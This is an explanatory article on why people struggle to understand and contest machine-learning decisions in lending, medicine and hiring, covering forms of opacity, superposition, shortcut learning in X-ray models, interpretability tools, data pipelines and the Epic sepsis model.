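# Black-box machine-learning decisions: why people struggle to challenge a model's output

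## What is a black-box decision system, and to whom is it closed?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see without being able to follow how one leads to the other. In decision-making, the term usually refers to machine-learning software, whose rules are fitted statistically to past cases rather than written by a programmer. Hospitals, banks, employers and courts use such software to produce recommendations, such as a likely diagnosis, a proposed loan refusal, a shortlist or a risk rating. The property of being a black box is called opacity, and it depends on the person. An engineer may be able to trace the workings of a credit model that neither a bank clerk nor a loan applicant can understand.

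### A loan application, step by step

Consumer lending is a convenient example because lenders have used scoring models for decades. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drafted with a working group of banks, describes how the parts of a decision system work together.

A model's inputs are called features, which are measured facts about a case. For a credit score, these typically include whether applicants have paid past debts on time, how much of their available credit they use, how long their accounts have been open, what kinds of accounts they have, and how many new ones they have recently applied for. Developers fit the model to the records of past borrowers whose outcomes they know. They adjust the numbers in a formula until it best separates the borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid.

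The traditional formula is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the products together and converts the sum into a probability of default, p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here the x's are the applicant's features and the b's are the weights. Anyone with the weights and a calculator can work out how much each feature changed the result.

Machine-learning models do not give each feature a fixed weight, so the importance of one fact can depend on another. In an example from FinRegLab, a recent missed payment on a card that the customer hardly uses may point to default much less strongly than one on a card in constant use. The direction of a feature's effect can also change. People who use an average share of their credit may be safer borrowers than people who use almost none or people close to their limit. Models that capture such patterns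 often predict better, which is why banks want them, but it is harder to explain how any single feature affected a particular case.

The model's output is converted into a score. The two most widely used general credit scores in the United States run from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for lower risk. They rank people by risk but do not give a fixed probability of default, because default rates rise and fall with the economy. The lender then sets the thresholds at which its decision changes, which are not part of the model. In FinRegLab's illustration, a lender automatically approves applicants at 700 or above, rejects those below 600 and reviews everyone in between. An applicant at 599 is rejected and one at 601 gets a review, although the model ranks them as almost the same risk. Finally, the lender may apply its own rules in addition to the score, and an employee may review the file and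 approve the recommendation.

A credit refusal can be wrong for several reasons. The credit file may contain a false entry, the model may give a true entry the wrong weight, the threshold may be too strict, or the reviewer may have approved a result that needed closer checking. The applicant receives much the same letter in each case.

### Who can see what

The developer, who builds or maintains the model, can see more of it than anyone else, including the training data, the code, the fitted numbers and the test results. The developer can also change an input, run the model again and compare the two outputs. But the developer usually doesn't know facts about a person that are missing from the record, such as a hospital stay that explains three late payments.

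The expert user is the professional who receives the model's output and decides what to do with it. In lending this is a loan officer, and in other settings it may be a radiologist or a judge. Expert users know their field and can see the case file and the score. They may also see a few listed reasons for the score, but they rarely have access to the model itself.

The decision subject, the person the decision is about, knows the facts of the case best but knows the least about the system. In the United States, FinRegLab explains, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to disclose the "principal reasons" for rejecting a credit applicant. When a credit score played a part, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a list of the key factors that hurt the score. But the applicant normally sees neither the weights nor the threshold, and cannot rerun the model with a corrected figure.

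Real institutions do not always divide the knowledge this way. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 53 employees and managers at a large bank and 11 people at the company that supplied its lending software. They call the bank Main Finance and the software CleverLoan. At first, consultants could change or ignore the software's loan advice. Since 2017 its output, including terms and conditions, has been final for private loans of up to 100,000 dollars. Consultants enter the customer's data and pass on the result, which they cannot influence or overrule. The University of Passau, where Mayer and Fiedler worked, adds in its account of the study that consultants must still give the customer a plausible justification for the decision.

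According to Strich and colleagues, the rules inside CleverLoan are comprehensible because European law requires it. But only a few people at the supplier know them, and the supplier does not share them with anyone at the bank, including managers. When a customer asks the consultant for the reason behind a decision, the consultant therefore does not know it.

### Secrecy, lack of training, and scale

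The remedy for a closed system depends on why it is closed to someone. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. They are intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to work. A useful test is to ask how much of each would remain if the owner published the code.

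CleverLoan is an example of secrecy. People at the supplier understand the rules but keep them within the company, so publishing the rules would end this form of opacity. With a machine-learning model, however, publishing only the training program would reveal very little, because that program can be short and quite generic, while the finished model's behaviour depends on the numbers that training produced.

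A decision system can be closed to people because they lack technical training. If a bank printed its whole logistic regression on the back of every refusal letter, the model would no longer be secret, but an applicant who had never met a logarithm still could not tell which entry led to the refusal. Someone else could now interpret the model for the applicant, such as a statistician, a consumer organisation or an expert witness. The applicant's obstacle would then be finding and paying for that help.

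Scale is harder to overcome than secrecy, because it remains a problem even when every part of a model is published. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, says its traditional scorecard contains up to 20 variables, and contrasts it with a machine-learning score made of thousands of shallow decision trees. Each tree is a short series of splits. One tree separates people who use more than 79% of their available credit from people who use less, and its later branches deal with the length of the credit history and total debt. A layperson could read that tree in a minute, but the score combines the results of thousands of them, and FICO itself calls it a challenge to determine which variables drive a particular prediction. Deep neural networks add a further obstacle, since their intermediate quantities need not correspond to anything that people have a name for.

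A system can also be opaque in more than one of these ways at once. If a court forced CleverLoan's supplier to hand over its rules, they would no longer be secret, but the consultants might not be able to understand them. People who call for "transparency" without specifying which form of opacity they mean risk removing one form and leaving the person affected little better off.

### Opaque to whom, and for how long?

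*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell's article never defines opacity itself, but identifies her machine-learning form of opacity as a variant of an older idea from the philosophy of science. That idea comes from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could not possibly know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

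Whether a model is opaque to someone making or challenging a decision depends partly on how much time they have. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes opacity as the inability of the person who has to decide, or answer for the result, to survey the steps in a timely manner. Suppose an analyst needs a month to trace one output of a credit model. The model is opaque to a loan officer with a queue of applications that afternoon, but it may not be to an applicant whose appeal takes a year, provided somebody pays the analyst.

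The word "relevant" also matters. Humphreys observes that one mathematician may count a step as part of a theorem's justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Similarly, an applicant does not need to know every multiplication, only the steps where a mistake would have changed the answer.

Philosophers have since defined opacity in different ways. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and treats opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. The objection with the most practical importance comes from Alvarado (2021), whose *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the person examining the system. If that is right, then for some systems, giving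 that person better training or more time would not help.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who doesn't know the reasons for a decision. Opacity is shallow when only the people subject to the decision don't know them. Müller's example is a bank that tells a customer "the system has decided" about a credit card, when the bank could find out why if it wanted to. In standard or "black box" opacity, which Müller ties to machine learning, the analysts and programmers don't know the reasons either. Opacity is deep when even experts' best efforts could not remove it.

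CleverLoan counts as shallow on this scheme because its supplier can find the reasons, even though the bank cannot. Deep opacity is harder to apply to a loan. Müller's argument for it concerns questions about datasets, such as whether a collection of records is truly anonymous. Nobody can answer that for certain, because a future method, or a combination with another dataset, might extract more than today's methods do. A loan refusal, by contrast, results from a finite calculation that is already over, and a developer who kept the model and the input can repeat it exactly. It is still difficult to explain what the calculation means, and Müller's argument about anonymity does not settle whether that difficulty is permanent.

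Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. In practice, a competent engineer may be unable to examine a model because it has too many connections, or because its owner retrains it every few weeks and replaces it before a review is complete. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are also opaque in principle, at least in core respects, though they exempt some small models. The exemption matters in lending, where the older scorecards are small enough to read.

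### Understanding, trusting and challenging an output

People who complain about black boxes tend to conflate three things they want: to understand an output, to know whether to trust it, and to be able to challenge it. A person can have any one of these without the others.

Müller argues that people who ask why a system turned them down want reasons that justify the decision, not merely an account of what caused it. A developer might show that an applicant's place of residence lowered the score, but this leaves open whether residence is an acceptable ground for refusing someone a loan. Müller expects the justification to come from the people who use the system rather than from the software, and says they should be able to explain the decisions they based on it. He also concedes that people are not especially good at explaining their own decisions, and that how much justification others can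 fairly demand depends on the stakes.

People can trust a system without understanding how it works. Physicists relied on Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate by repeated random sampling, although some were inscrutable in practice, as Crooked Timber notes. Humphreys calls it a "long-standing issue" whether users of a scientific instrument must know its inner workings to know that its readings are accurate. A good record can justify relying on a system in general, but it is of little use to an applicant who suspects that the system got her case wrong.

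Challenging a model's output requires evidence against it and somebody with the power to change it, but not always an understanding of the system. Wood and Rebera describe a security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. The operator looks at the video, sees no weapon and can drop the matter. The operator still does not know why the software flagged the man, but this hardly matters because the video was enough to check the output.

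A refused loan allows no such check. The score predicts a default that has not happened, and the refusal ensures that nobody will see whether the applicant would have repaid that loan. Her case has to rest largely on flaws in the process, such as a false entry in the data or a feature that should have counted for less, but the black box hides that process from her. The information she needs also depends on whether she is contesting the refusal as a mistake or seeking recourse, which means accepting it and asking what to change before she applies again.

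Having a human in the process does not guarantee the power to change anything either. Wood and Rebera point out that people assigned to oversee a system may understand it too poorly, be unable to follow every step, or be too slow to step in. The consultants at Main Finance had no means of reversing a refusal. Even if the supplier had explained every rule in CleverLoan to them, they could only have given their customers better reasons for it.

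## Why can nobody read the reasons off a deep network?

A deep neural network is a long chain of additions and multiplications, and a developer with the file can inspect every number in it. But it is hard to tell what the intermediate numbers represent and which of them determined the output. This difficulty begins in a network with only two inputs, although anyone can still read one that small.

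### A loan network with two inputs

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result. A layer is a group of units that process the same inputs in parallel. A deep network has several layers, and each passes its outputs to the next as inputs.

Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each weighted sum. One such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. Without a nonlinear function, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could do no more than a traditional scorecard.

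Imagine a lender whose network has one ReLU unit and two features. The feature x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a missed payment on record and 0 if not. The feature x₂ is 1 if the applicant has moved house within a year. The estimated risk of default is

risk = 0.2 + 0.6 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and the lender refuses anyone above a threshold of 0.5.

| Missed payment (x₁) | Moved within a year (x₂) | Total inside the unit | Risk | Decision |
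|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | refuse |

Suppose an applicant with both marks, the missed payment and the house move, asks which one led to her refusal. Deleting either one would lower her risk from 0.8 to 0.2. The two together raise it by only 0.6, so they cannot each account for the whole increase. For an applicant with a clean file, adding either mark alone changes nothing. The increase comes from the combination, and the network contains no number for the missed payment's share of it. A feature attribution method, which gives each feature part of the credit, might report 0.3 for each, but that split comes from the method's own rule for dividing the increase.

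Unlike in a logistic regression, a missed payment here counts for nothing in one file and decides the outcome in another.

A simple formula can still describe the network's output for the refused applicant. As long as the ReLU unit stays on, the network computes −0.4 + 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂. This gives 0.8 for her, and correctly gives 0.2 if one mark is removed. For somebody with neither mark, the formula gives −0.4, which is not a valid probability, while the network gives 0.2. In larger ReLU networks too, each unit is either on or off for any single input, so the calculation reduces to a weighted sum. That sum is exact for that input and for inputs close to it, but may be badly wrong for others.

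The small network is still not a black box, because "You have a missed payment and you moved recently" is a complete reason for refusing the applicant. If she shows that either entry is false, the refusal is no longer justified.

### From five numbers to seven million

The loan network has five fitted numbers: a weight of 1 on each feature, the constant −1, the multiplier 0.6 and the starting risk of 0.2. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays using DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network, which had 6,963,081 fitted numbers. A person reading one number per second without a break would need more than 80 days, and would learn nothing about pneumonia from them. Zech and colleagues point out that good practice in medical research is to report every variable and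 coefficient in a predictive model, which they regard as incompatible with deep learning.

Language models are larger still. Gemma-2-2B, which researchers often choose for experiments because it is small, has more than two billion parameters, the general term for such fitted numbers.

The number of possible combinations of feature values grows faster than the number of parameters. Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of applicant, which fit in a table. Twenty make 1,048,576. The pneumonia network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has too many possible versions to list in any table. A developer could still write out the weighted sum that holds for one patient's film, as for the loan applicant above, but it would contain a weight for each of 50,176 pixels, and radiologists do not diagnose pneumonia from the brightness of single pixels.

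A more promising approach is to ignore the individual weights and look at what each unit responds to. This works in the loan network, where anyone could label the only unit because it switches on for people with both marks. It would also work in a large network if the units there responded to things people have names for.

### Three concepts in two units

Researchers who look for the images or texts that activate a given unit in a deep network often find an unrelated mixture, and they call such units polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions units in an image network that respond clearly to curves, but adds that units that respond to a single feature seem to be rare in large language models.

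One reason is that a network can spread a concept over several units and use each unit for several concepts, which is called a distributed representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Superposition goes further: the network represents more concepts than it has units. Earlier papers had speculated about this, and Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, demonstrated it in networks small enough to understand completely.

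The simplest case has three concepts and two units. Let the concepts be irregular income, a recent move and a disputed bill, and let the network store each one as a pair of readings:

- irregular income: (1, 0)
- recent move: (−0.5, 0.87)
- disputed bill: (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn on paper, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. An analyst who reads −0.5 on unit 1 cannot tell whether the applicant has moved house or disputed a bill. The analyst can tell by reading unit 2 as well, but only if they already know where the arrows point.

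The next layer can recover the concepts in a similar way. To test for a recent move, it multiplies the two readings by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the results. If a recent move is the only concept present, its test gives 1 and the other tests give −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so only the recent move registers. If the applicant has both moved and disputed a bill, the readings add up to (−1, 0), and the test for each of those concepts gives 0.5. If all three concepts are present, the readings cancel to (0, 0), the same as if none were.

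Superposition is therefore useful when concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues varied how often concepts were present in a network that had to store five of them in two units. When all five were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers can store far more concepts, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units.

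These were tiny networks with artificial data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how far the results carry over to real ones. Three years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still treated it as an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. Researchers observe polysemantic units whatever the cause, and these units make a network hard to read. An auditor who searches for the one unit that stands for an applicant's neighbourhood may therefore find nothing, even in a network that makes heavy use of neighbourhood.

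### Right answers by the wrong route

Ordinary training is not designed to push a network towards tidy concepts that a loan officer would recognise, though training could in theory do so. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the recorded outcomes. For example, if a borrower defaulted, recorded as 1, and the network gave a risk of 0.8, one common loss is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. The loss would be the same however the network had calculated 0.8.

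Suppose that in the lender's old records every applicant with both a missed payment and a recent move came through the same broker, and that the broker sent nobody else. A network that adds 0.6 for this broker and ignores the other facts then gives the same output on every record as the loan network above, and so has the same loss. But if the broker later sends an applicant with a clean file, one network approves the applicant and the other refuses. Researchers call such disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

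A network's method can be unfamiliar but sound. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock face, using Fourier transforms, a technique from the mathematics of waves. Its sums were correct, but researchers worked out its method only afterwards. Other methods, known as shortcuts, work only on the data at hand. The same review mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

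Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled positive for pneumonia in the records, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on X-rays that were not in its training data.

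They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen film with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen film without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test of the jointly trained network | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH films mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai films only | 0.805 |
| NIH films only | 0.733 |
| Indiana films | 0.815 |

The network ranked a mixture of films from both training hospitals much better than it ranked films from either hospital alone. Part of its success on the mixture probably came from telling the hospitals apart, since a film from Mount Sinai was far more likely to be positive. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ranked patients only by hospital, ignoring the X-ray, scored 0.861. This suggests that the network's 0.931 on the mixture overstated its ability from the start, so its 0.815 at Indiana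 does not show that a very good network became much worse at a new hospital. The Indiana estimate is also rough, because only 39 films there were positive.

To isolate the cause, the researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, a network trained on the set scored 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network relied more on the difference between the hospitals when that difference was larger.

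Many features of a film showed which hospital it came from. One was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have helped much, because most regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital. A separate network that the researchers trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. Within Mount Sinai, a network could separate ward patients from emergency patients without error. The researchers learned only afterwards, by going through images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

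A shortcut can harm a patient even when it raises average accuracy. A doctor who knows that pneumonia is common on a certain ward may unknowingly count that fact twice if the network has already raised the score because of signs that the film comes from that ward. Zech and colleagues also describe a possible failure in detecting a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect tubes. In an emergency department, it could then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

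It is easier to show that a network could take a shortcut than to show that it did. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns that a model's internal numbers may reveal which hospital an image came from even when the model doesn't use that information for the diagnosis. In one test it reports, several of 20 large models for tissue images grouped the images more strongly by medical centre than by biology. In another experiment, a researcher filtered the hospital signal out of one such model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the model apparently had little need of the hospital signal for the diagnosis.

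Changing an image and watching the output gives more direct evidence. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied the kind of network that other teams had presented as an accurate detector of COVID-19. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches. They also warn that tests at new hospitals do not catch every shortcut, since some, such as the patient's position in the image, can be present at both the old and new hospitals.

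Simpler models in the same study did no better on outside data, which suggests that the data was largely at fault. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this, reporting telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a COVID-19 collection that computer scientists had compiled, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful data collection can therefore remove some shortcuts before training begins. Depth makes shortcuts harder to find. Any auditor could see a weight on the broker's name in a scorecard, but even the developers of a network with seven million parameters may need an experiment to discover that it uses the name.

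### Tracing a computation from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the computations inside a trained network. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Even the splitting is difficult, because single units are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated concepts), the larger components of language models have similar problems, and some concepts seem to extend over several layers.

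The most popular remedy is a second, much wider network that acts as a dictionary. It re-expresses the readings of the original units as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Researchers hope that each entry will match one concept. They can check how much information is lost by putting the translated readings back into the model. When one team did this with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power, so the readable version was missing much of what GPT-4 used. A longer dictionary loses less but takes more computing power to train, and in the extreme case it would have a separate entry for every example and explain nothing.

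Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produced individual answers. They built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original using 30 million units that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which units were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the final answer. They removed the weak connections and manually grouped units with related meanings.

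In their introductory example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows units for Dallas activating units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas units in the original model and activated the units for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real. The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the person who asked could not have told from the answer alone which of the two routes the model had used.

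Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs contain "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those. The method also takes as given how the model moves information from one word to another. The researchers caution that if a safety audit using such graphs found no problem, that would be only weak evidence that none existed, because the method could easily have missed it. The same caution would apply if a bank offered a graph showing no influence from an applicant's neighbourhood as proof that the neighbourhood played no part in a refusal.

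A newer technique, the Jacobian lens, gives a quicker but less complete view. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the internal readings would alter the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, now or later in the text, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. Applied to a single case, it gives a ranked list of words the model is inclined to produce, including some that never appear in its answer. In one example, the list showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in code it was reading.

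Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, its lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers, and it misses most of the model's internal concepts. If a language model assessed a loan file and "arrears" appeared high on the list, an analyst would know that the concept was active, but not how much it had contributed to the recommendation. To find that out, the analyst would have to suppress the concept and run the case again. The lens also cannot produce a list for a network that outputs only a probability of default, because such a network has no vocabulary.

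Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They also list false confidence as a risk of interpretability research, since a partial explanation can lead people to think they understand a model better than they do.

### What a trace costs, and who could use one

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot the main mechanisms of a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, with more time needed for follow-up tests. Anthropic has said the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. A loan file or a patient's record can run to thousands of words. If a loan officer had 20 applications in a day and each needed one to two hours, the graphs alone would take 20 to 40 hours. If a quarter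 of them gave a satisfying account, as with prompts to one language model, the officer could explain about five of the 20 decisions. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate for loan files.

The amount of human labour needed is falling quickly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the description of attribution graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do the grouping, which had taken researchers one to two hours per graph. This cost around 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and around 60 cents for a denser one. On 100 questions of the Dallas type, the automated version found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97.

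At 60 cents a file, the cost of labour would no longer prevent a lender from tracing every refusal. But Patel and colleagues tested only one small model, Gemma-2-2B, on fairly simple tasks, and when they tried arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew was there. That is discouraging for lending, where much depends on amounts, dates and ratios. The price also excludes the dictionary or replacement model that the graph requires. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary for one layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself, and that a dictionary trained on the wrong kind of text may lack the concept an investigator is looking for.

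Researchers read the graphs in these studies. Lindsey and colleagues built their interface for their own team and say that it takes some time to learn. Neither they nor Patel and colleagues test whether a clinician could use a graph to reject a wrong diagnosis, or a loan officer could use one to correct a refusal. A developer or a well-funded expert witness might use the method in a long dispute, where spending a few days on one output is practical.

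Tracing a model also requires access to it. Anthropic released its tracing software in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and outsiders can run it on popular models whose weights are public. The consultants at Main Finance could not have used it on CleverLoan, because they could not obtain even the written rules from its supplier, let alone the model.

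## Where does the trail break between the data and the recommendation on the screen?

In a deployed system, other software prepares the data before the model runs, and rules can change the model's output before anyone sees it. A recruiter or doctor who asks why a recommendation appeared may therefore get a correct explanation of the model that leaves out the actual cause.

### From an application to a shortlist

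Suppose an employer buys a screening service to fill a vacancy. The recruiter, who is the expert user here, sees ten names, each with a star rating. The table shows how the data led to that list.

| Step | What happens | What the recruiter cannot see | Who may still have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Applicants upload a CV, and the screening firm buys work histories from a data supplier | Which entries came from the applicant | The supplier and the screening firm |
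| Cleaning | Software merges duplicate records, fills in blanks and standardises job titles | The original entries | The screening firm, if it kept the raw files |
| Features | Software reduces the CV to measured facts, such as "gap: 24 months" | Which facts it used and which it dropped | The firm's developers |
| Embedding | A network turns the features into a list of learned numbers | The numbers and what they represent | The firm has the numbers, but nobody may know what they represent |
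| Scoring and ranking | The model scores all applicants against the vacancy and sorts them | The exact scores | The firm, if it logged them |
| Business rules | A setting removes applicants who live more than 50 km away | Whether a missing applicant ranked low or fell under the rule | Whoever configured the rule |
| Display | The screen shows the top ten and converts scores into stars | How close the eleventh applicant came | The firm, if it logged the full ranking |

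Data cleaning can destroy information as well as hide it. If an applicant leaves an end date blank and the software fills in a guess, every later step treats the guess like any other date. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe making a similar substitution when they prepared a model for the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Where a record had no entry for oxygen delivery, they entered "room air", meaning that the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. This default is reasonable, but if a nurse forgot to record an oxygen mask, the model would receive false information about the patient.

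Business rules can make an explanation of the model irrelevant. Suppose the distance rule removed an applicant who then asked why she was rejected. The screening firm could explain fully and accurately how the network scored her, even though her score had nothing to do with the result. The person who knows the real reason may be a manager who set the rule two years ago and has since left.

Tracing one rejection can require several organisations to cooperate, because the data supplier never sees the score, the screening firm doesn't know whether the work history is true, and the recruiter may not know that the distance rule exists.

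### How a recommender ranks two candidates

Many deep-learning recommenders rank by comparing embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that represent people, documents or items. In hiring, one network can turn each CV into an embedding and another can do the same for each job advertisement. Developers train both networks on past applications, adjusting the weights until pairs of CVs and advertisements that led to an interview tend to score higher than pairs that did not. To score a candidate for a job, the system multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results.

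Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the job is (0.6, −0.2), candidate A is (0.9, 0.5) and candidate B is (0.7, −0.3).

A: 0.6 × 0.9 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44

B: 0.6 × 0.7 + (−0.2) × (−0.3) = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48

With one place on the shortlist, B gets it and the system drops A. A is ahead on the first number and loses because of the second, so A would ask what the second number measures, but it has no name. Training rewarded only the final scores, and other numbers would have produced the same scores. For example, swapping the two numbers in each pair and then reversing the sign of the new first number changes the job to (0.2, 0.6), A to (−0.5, 0.9) and B to (0.3, 0.7). The scores are still 0.44 and 0.48, but A is now behind on the first number and ahead on the second.

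Suppose A discovers that the software missed a certificate on the CV. Adding it could change both of A's numbers, and A cannot work out how without running the network again. If the corrected embedding were (0.9, 0.2), A would score 0.50 and win the place, so the error would have changed the outcome. If it were (0.9, 0.4), A would score 0.46 and still lose.

A's result also depends on B's data. If B had invented a qualification, and an honest CV would have given (0.6, −0.3), B's true score would be 0.42 and A should have won. A could check every line of their own file and find nothing wrong. The employer may refuse to show A B's file for privacy reasons. Rejected applicants have sued over hiring software, but few people will go to court to find out whether a competitor told the truth. A loan applicant facing a fixed threshold does not have this problem, because no other applicant's score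 affects the decision.

### When the model predicts something else

Another gap is that the interview records used to train the recommender show whom past recruiters invited, while the employer wants to know who would do the job well. The model's target, the outcome it learns to predict, is therefore a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to measure. A recruiter who reads "strong match" on the screen may not realise that it means the candidate resembles people whom past recruiters invited.

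In the best-known example, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined software used in American health care to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same score. Someone could have checked every feature and weight without noticing anything wrong, since the model was doing what its developers had trained it to do. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with separate measures of the patients' health.

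The developer knows what the model was trained to predict, but the expert user often sees only the name on the screen, such as "risk" or "need", and has no reason to suspect that the model predicts something else.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hospitals try to catch it early because delay makes death more likely. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that recalculated every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

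Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, describe what doctors and nurses saw in two emergency departments in Houston. A pop-up interrupted anyone who opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, the threshold Epic recommended. Staff had no warning that a patient with a score of 5 was close to the threshold.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. About one alert in eight was correct. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics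 in time, the cases where an alert would have been most useful.

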